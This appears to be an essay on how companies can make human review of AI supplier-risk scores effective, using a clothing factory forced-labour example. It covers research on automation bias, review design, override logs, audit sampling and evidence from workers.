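A reviewer needs independent evidence, time, skill, authority to overrule the software, and an employer who doesn't punish overruling. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. They list four things an effective overseer must have: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (someone exhausted may lack it) and the motivation to do the job properly. By that standard, a skilled buyer who can't hold up an order isn't an effective overseer.

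In the jacket factory example, skill might mean knowing that a fee paid to a recruiter abroad can leave a worker in debt for a year. Authority might mean that the buyer can delay the order for two weeks to ask about such fees. The buyer also needs to know that the delay won't count against the team's savings target.

Enough time for reviewers is probably the easiest condition for effective review for a company to neglect. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies how governments use algorithms, observes that the people who review automated bans on Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

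In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, twelve people in four groups of three checked how an AI had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops explored people's experiences and didn't measure which approach caught more errors.

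Reviewers who concentrate on borderline supplier scores would miss a factory whose false answers lowered its score to 0.20, well below the threshold of 0.50.

### Can a human check make a bad tool acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies on human oversight. Green objects that people are bad at the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can do harm by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can answer critics of a doubtful algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision, but if that person rarely corrects the algorithm, the promise changes little except who is blamed for errors.

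The same could happen in sourcing. The vendor can say its score is only advice, the company can say a buyer decides, and the buyer can say the score was low.

Green wants institutions to take over the main responsibility for oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm. A company has no voters, but it could require similar evidence before buying a scoring tool and let unions comment.

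Some field evidence on human reviewers is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child protection staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which predicted how likely the child was to end up in foster care, and they were free to ignore it.

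When child protection teams had access to the algorithm's score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The teams didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they spent less time searching through family history and paid more attention to recent changes. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the algorithm than the algorithm would have done alone, but they didn't test the algorithm alone.

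These results weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. But Green's second objection, that oversight rules make it easier to adopt bad tools, could still be right, because a good tool with capable reviewers can help either way. The social workers also had a recent report from someone who was worried about a particular child. Many buyers have nothing comparable, and a buyer with only a score and a folder of policies is in a much weaker position to catch errors.

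In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose defining oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Under this definition, a person's signature on every decision does not prove that oversight is working. They also divide oversight into layers. In sourcing, for example, a buyer might stop one wrong decision, a risk team might look for patterns across hundreds of decisions and change the tool, and a compliance officer might enforce the law and the company's contracts.

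### Judging first and slowing down

A company can keep a score from influencing a buyer too early by hiding it until the buyer has recorded a judgment, or by making the buyer pause before accepting it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested both methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

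Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. They helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A software vendor whose customers complain about extra clicks therefore has a commercial reason to leave such steps out.

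Judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation can also make people too attached to their own opinion. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't make them take longer.

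Buyers could judge the last few bidders on a large contract before seeing the software's scores, but they can't do this for all 2,000 suppliers, because the software is meant to save them that work. The company could also hide the scores of a small random set of suppliers each month and compare the buyers' judgments with the software's. Either could be wrong, but a disagreement shows where to look for more evidence.

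### Explanations and missing data

Explaining an AI's answers may not help reviewers find its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

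An explanation can help a buyer decide which input to check. If the screen shows that the questionnaire lowered a jacket factory's score by 0.15, the buyer can ask for evidence on that point. But the buyer finds the error by following up, and one who reads the explanation and moves on may only feel more confident in the score.

Showing reviewers an AI's uncertainty has similar limits. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) gave people an AI's predictions of whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When the screen also showed the AI's confidence in each prediction, people relied on it more where it was confident and less where it wasn't, but their decisions didn't become more accurate overall. The researchers suggest that improving accuracy may depend on whether people know something the AI doesn't, since knowing that a prediction is uncertain doesn't give them a better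 one.

Showing which of a supplier's data is missing or unverified, and the range of scores that could result, is probably more useful than showing a confidence percentage. However, many suppliers will have ranges that cross the threshold. If 600 of the 2,000 do, and each needs a two-hour follow-up, the company will have 1,200 hours of extra work. It can reduce that by starting with the suppliers it is about to order from.

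### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each notice 60% of errors independently, together they notice 84%. They notice fewer if they tend to miss the same errors. For example, if 40% of errors leave no trace in the file, a second person reading the same file can't find those either.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automated system, and just as likely to miss a problem that the system hadn't flagged.

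In the same experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no less likely to miss a problem the system didn't report. In sourcing, the first error resembles acting on a false alarm about a supplier, and the second resembles accepting a false clearance. If the result carries over, such training would help least with the errors that let abuse continue. The simulation was very different from purchasing, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to count an annual training session as proof of good oversight.

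A second reviewer should have different evidence from the first. One could read the documents while the other phones a local union, and each should write down a conclusion before seeing the other's. This takes roughly twice as much staff time as a single review, so a company can do it for only a small share of its decisions.

### Stricter review for decisions that are hard to reverse

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three roles for people: approving every decision, watching the system and stepping in when something unusual happens, or setting its goals and checking the overall results. Approving every decision gives people the most control, but it is the slowest and turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. It makes sense to save individual approval for decisions that are hard to undo and would do serious harm if wrong.

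*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how human review of a purchasing agent might work. The agent places routine reorders by itself, but a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director. The director sees the terms, the evidence about the supplier and the rule that triggered the review, and can approve, change or reject the deal. If the agent's negotiations look riskier over a few months, the company can lower the limit below which the agent acts alone.

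*Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a similar scenario, in which the agent pauses for approval when a purchase exceeds a set amount. The paper recommends automatic rules mainly for conditions that software can check clearly before the purchase, such as the price. It leaves the fairness of a supplier ranking to human judgment and later audits. Both scenarios are illustrations, and neither work reports a test of whether the approvals catch errors.

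A spending limit would also miss some of the most harmful decisions. Dropping the jacket factory costs the clothing company nothing, so it wouldn't trigger a review, even though 120 people could lose their jobs. A better rule would require approval to drop a supplier or to cut its orders by more than, say, 30%. If the company made 60 such decisions a year and each review took four hours, the reviews would take one person about six weeks.

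If people reviewed only decisions to drop suppliers, they would catch only false alarms. The company would also need to review some approvals, such as a first large order from a factory in a high-risk sector that passed based only on its own answers. The company can leave a supplier later, but that won't give workers back the months they spent in debt to a recruiter.

### When the screen leaves only one choice

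Software can prevent mistakes by taking bad options away from the reviewer, but the reviewer may then no longer feel responsible for the result. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who watched videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI let participants select from six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group.

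In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the outcome and had known less about the situation. There was no significant difference between having two, four or six actions, so two real choices were apparently enough to make people feel responsible.

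The experiment doesn't show whether restricting options helps people catch an AI's errors, because the AI always left the correct action available in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy. People with one option made better decisions because that option was correct. Cutting the number of options from six to two didn't improve accuracy. Faas and colleagues ask whether a human overseer is worth having if performance improves only when the person has nothing left to decide.

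Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because that couldn't save the drone. Buyers may be in a similar position. If an agent has already negotiated the contract and the only alternative to approving it is to have no jackets next season, the buyer has no real choice. The buyer would have one with a second qualified factory or enough time to investigate the first.

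### Override logs and planted errors

A log of overrides, which records when people rejected a recommendation and why, is mainly useful because it can show patterns that no single decision would reveal. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could depart from a recommendation linked to a risk score. Judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk. If 40 of the clothing company's last 50 overridden flags concerned the cheapest bidder, its managers would have good reason to ask whether buyers were correcting the software or trying to save money.

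*Beyond Task Success* suggests logging who approved an action, when, and under which rule or exception. Such a log proves that a person clicked, but it would be more useful if it also recorded what evidence the person opened. If a buyer approved 200 factories in an afternoon without opening a file, the log would then show that the review was a formality.

Requiring buyers to explain overrides in a log can also discourage them from overriding, for example if rejecting a score takes 200 words and accepting it takes one click. The company could ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances too, so that buyers have to be ready to justify following the score as well as rejecting it.

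An override log doesn't include the errors that reviewers missed. A company could measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting some, as airport security software does when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The clothing company could take 20 old files on factories where it later confirmed abuse, show buyers each file with the low risk score it had at the time, and count how many the buyers question. It would have to remove these files before anyone placed an order.

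Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Violators make up less than 0.5% of the clothing company's cleared suppliers. Reading supplier files is a different task, but reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of violators when violators are rare.

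### Constructor University's division of work

Omid Fatahi Valilai, Mohammadreza Rezaei and Sridhar Sreemulnath Iyer at Constructor University developed a framework meant to build human checks into supplier selection from the start. They published it in *Machine Learning with Applications* in 2026 as *A governed framework combining large language models and human oversight for supplier selection*. The German science news service idw carried an announcement of the work, *Accountable AI* (2026).

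The framework gives each part of the work to the people, language model or rules that seem best suited to it. The language model interprets the purchasing request, organises and analyses the evidence that suppliers provide, and explains the results in ordinary language. Explicit rules do the analytical part. People intervene at key stages and remain responsible for the assumptions, the evidence and the final decision.

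For the jacket order, the model might extract a 48-hour working week from a factory's bid. A buyer would check that figure against the bid before a fixed formula turned it into part of the score. The buyer could then tell whether a mistake came from the extraction or from the formula, which is an advantage over letting a language model choose the factory directly. The check wouldn't reveal whether the factory had misstated its hours in the bid.

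idw describes a design, which isn't evidence that people at the checkpoints catch mistakes. A convincing test would plant wrong extractions and false supplier claims and compare how many of each the reviewers found with and without the framework.

Researchers often test automated recommendation systems by measuring their agreement with experts. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multicriteria Decision-Making for Supplier Selection* (2026) combines a weighted score with a small language model to assess 362 Vietnamese textile and clothing companies, and reports 78.3% agreement with experts. Such agreement doesn't show which forms of human review catch errors, because experts and software can rely on the same false certificates.

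According to Supply Chain Now, research on bids for IT projects suggests that language models are good at checking whether a supplier meets minimum requirements but may be much less reliable at judging which supplier is better. A company could therefore have people review a sample of the requirement checks and spend most of their time comparing suppliers.

### How many cleared suppliers to audit

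None of these designs can reveal abuse that leaves no trace in the file. To find it, the company has to audit some of the suppliers its software has cleared. In the clothing company's case, 8 of the 1,772 cleared suppliers use forced labour. If it audits n of them at random and its auditors recognise every case, the chance of finding at least one violator is

1 − [(1,772 − n) ÷ 1,772] × [(1,771 − n) ÷ 1,771] × … × [(1,765 − n) ÷ 1,765]

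Each of the eight fractions is the chance that one more violator escapes the sample, given that the previous ones did. The table also shows what happens if the auditors recognise only half of the violators they visit.

| Random audits | Chance of finding at least one, perfect auditors | Chance if auditors miss half | Average number found, perfect auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 20% | 0.5 |
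| 250 | 70% | 44% | 1.1 |
| 550 | 95% | 74% | 2.5 |
| 1,100 | Over 99% | 95% | 5.0 |

Even 550 perfect audits would leave more than five of the eight violators undiscovered on average. Few companies would pay for that many audits of suppliers that their software rates as safe.

A small sample can still reveal whether the software is failing badly. Suppose the company audited a random sample of 100 cleared suppliers, using audits that never miss a violation, and found no forced labour. It could be fairly confident that no more than about 50 of the cleared suppliers were violators, because if there were 51, the sample would miss them all only about 5% of the time. A manager who reported this result as proof that the cleared suppliers were clean would be badly overstating it.

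The company can find more violators by auditing where a false clearance is most likely. Suppose 400 of the cleared suppliers, including the jacket factory, passed only because of their own unverified answers, and six of the eight violators are among them. Auditing 100 of these 400 at random would give an 82% chance of finding at least one violator. The company would learn nothing about the other 1,372 suppliers, so it should also audit a few of those.

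### Evidence from workers

Workers know things about a factory that its documents leave out, and companies can learn about them through surveys, complaint channels, unions and visits. This evidence is most useful when it goes directly to the reviewer. If the software averages it with ten other inputs, a serious complaint may change the score by only a few hundredths.

Phone surveys are the cheapest way to reach many workers. Eller and Duval explain that &Wider asks factual questions about what workers see around them, not how satisfied they are, and that nobody can trace an answer to an individual. An algorithm looks for odd patterns that might mean someone has influenced the answers. Ulula also looks for suspicious patterns, and randomises its surveys to make coaching harder. These precautions are sensible, but a factory where a manager tells everyone what to press could produce similar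 results to one where everyone is content.

Averages can also hide an abuse that affects few people. Suppose the jacket factory has 300 workers and holds the passports of ten migrants. A random survey of 60 workers has about a 90% chance of reaching at least one of the ten, but on average it reaches only two. If only those two report the problem, they make up 3% of the answers, and a dashboard might still show the factory as green. &Wider's approach of treating workers as observers could help, because some of the other 290 may know about the passports. The company should also ask the vendor to report any answer that suggests forced labour, however rare.

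Workers may stop answering if nothing changes. &Wider's chief executive, Lea Esterhuizen, has warned of "extractive" data collection that serves the compliance market but brings workers no follow-up.

Complaint channels let workers choose what to report and when. Ulula offers one alongside its surveys. Prewave also has a whistleblower system, but according to Eller and Duval, it seems to play little or no part in Prewave's risk analysis. A channel works only if workers know about it, trust it and don't expect to lose their jobs for using it. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of conditions. A factory with a trusted hotline may receive thirty complaints a year while an abusive one receives none, so software that only counted complaints would penalise the better factory.

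The Fair Food Program, which began on Florida tomato farms, has a stronger channel for worker complaints. Workers can call a 24-hour hotline, independent staff investigate, and farms may not retaliate. Large buyers have agreed to stop buying from farms that the program suspends, which gives farms a reason to fix problems and workers a reason to call. The system needs binding agreements with buyers and a permanent staff, so it is much more expensive than posting a hotline number.

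Unlike surveys and hotlines, unions can negotiate a solution and protect the people who speak up. In April 2013, workers in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh saw cracks in its walls. Managers ordered them back inside the next morning, and the building collapsed that day, killing more than 1,100 people. Human Rights Watch pointed out that none of the building's clothing factories had a union, which might have helped workers refuse. Eller and Duval worry that surveys of individual workers bypass unions and weaken collective representation.

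A buyer can't rely on unions everywhere. China doesn't allow independent unions, and some employers elsewhere set up unions they control. Even an independent union may not speak for migrants or agency workers who aren't members. The buyer should find out who elected the representatives and whether they can meet without management.

Site visits can confirm what the other sources suggest. A visitor can see a locked exit or a crowded dormitory that no survey asked about. Factories can prepare for announced audits, so arriving without notice and interviewing workers away from the site helps. This costs more, and workers may still be afraid to talk to a stranger they associate with their employer's customer.

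Worker reports can also help a company choose which cleared suppliers to visit. Suppose an independent complaint channel receives credible reports from half of the clothing company's factories that use forced labour and from 5% of those that don't. Among the 1,772 cleared suppliers, it would receive reports from four of the eight violators and about 88 other factories. The company would reach four violators by visiting those 92 factories, while 92 random visits would reach fewer than one on average. It would still miss the other four violators, where workers may have been too frightened to call.
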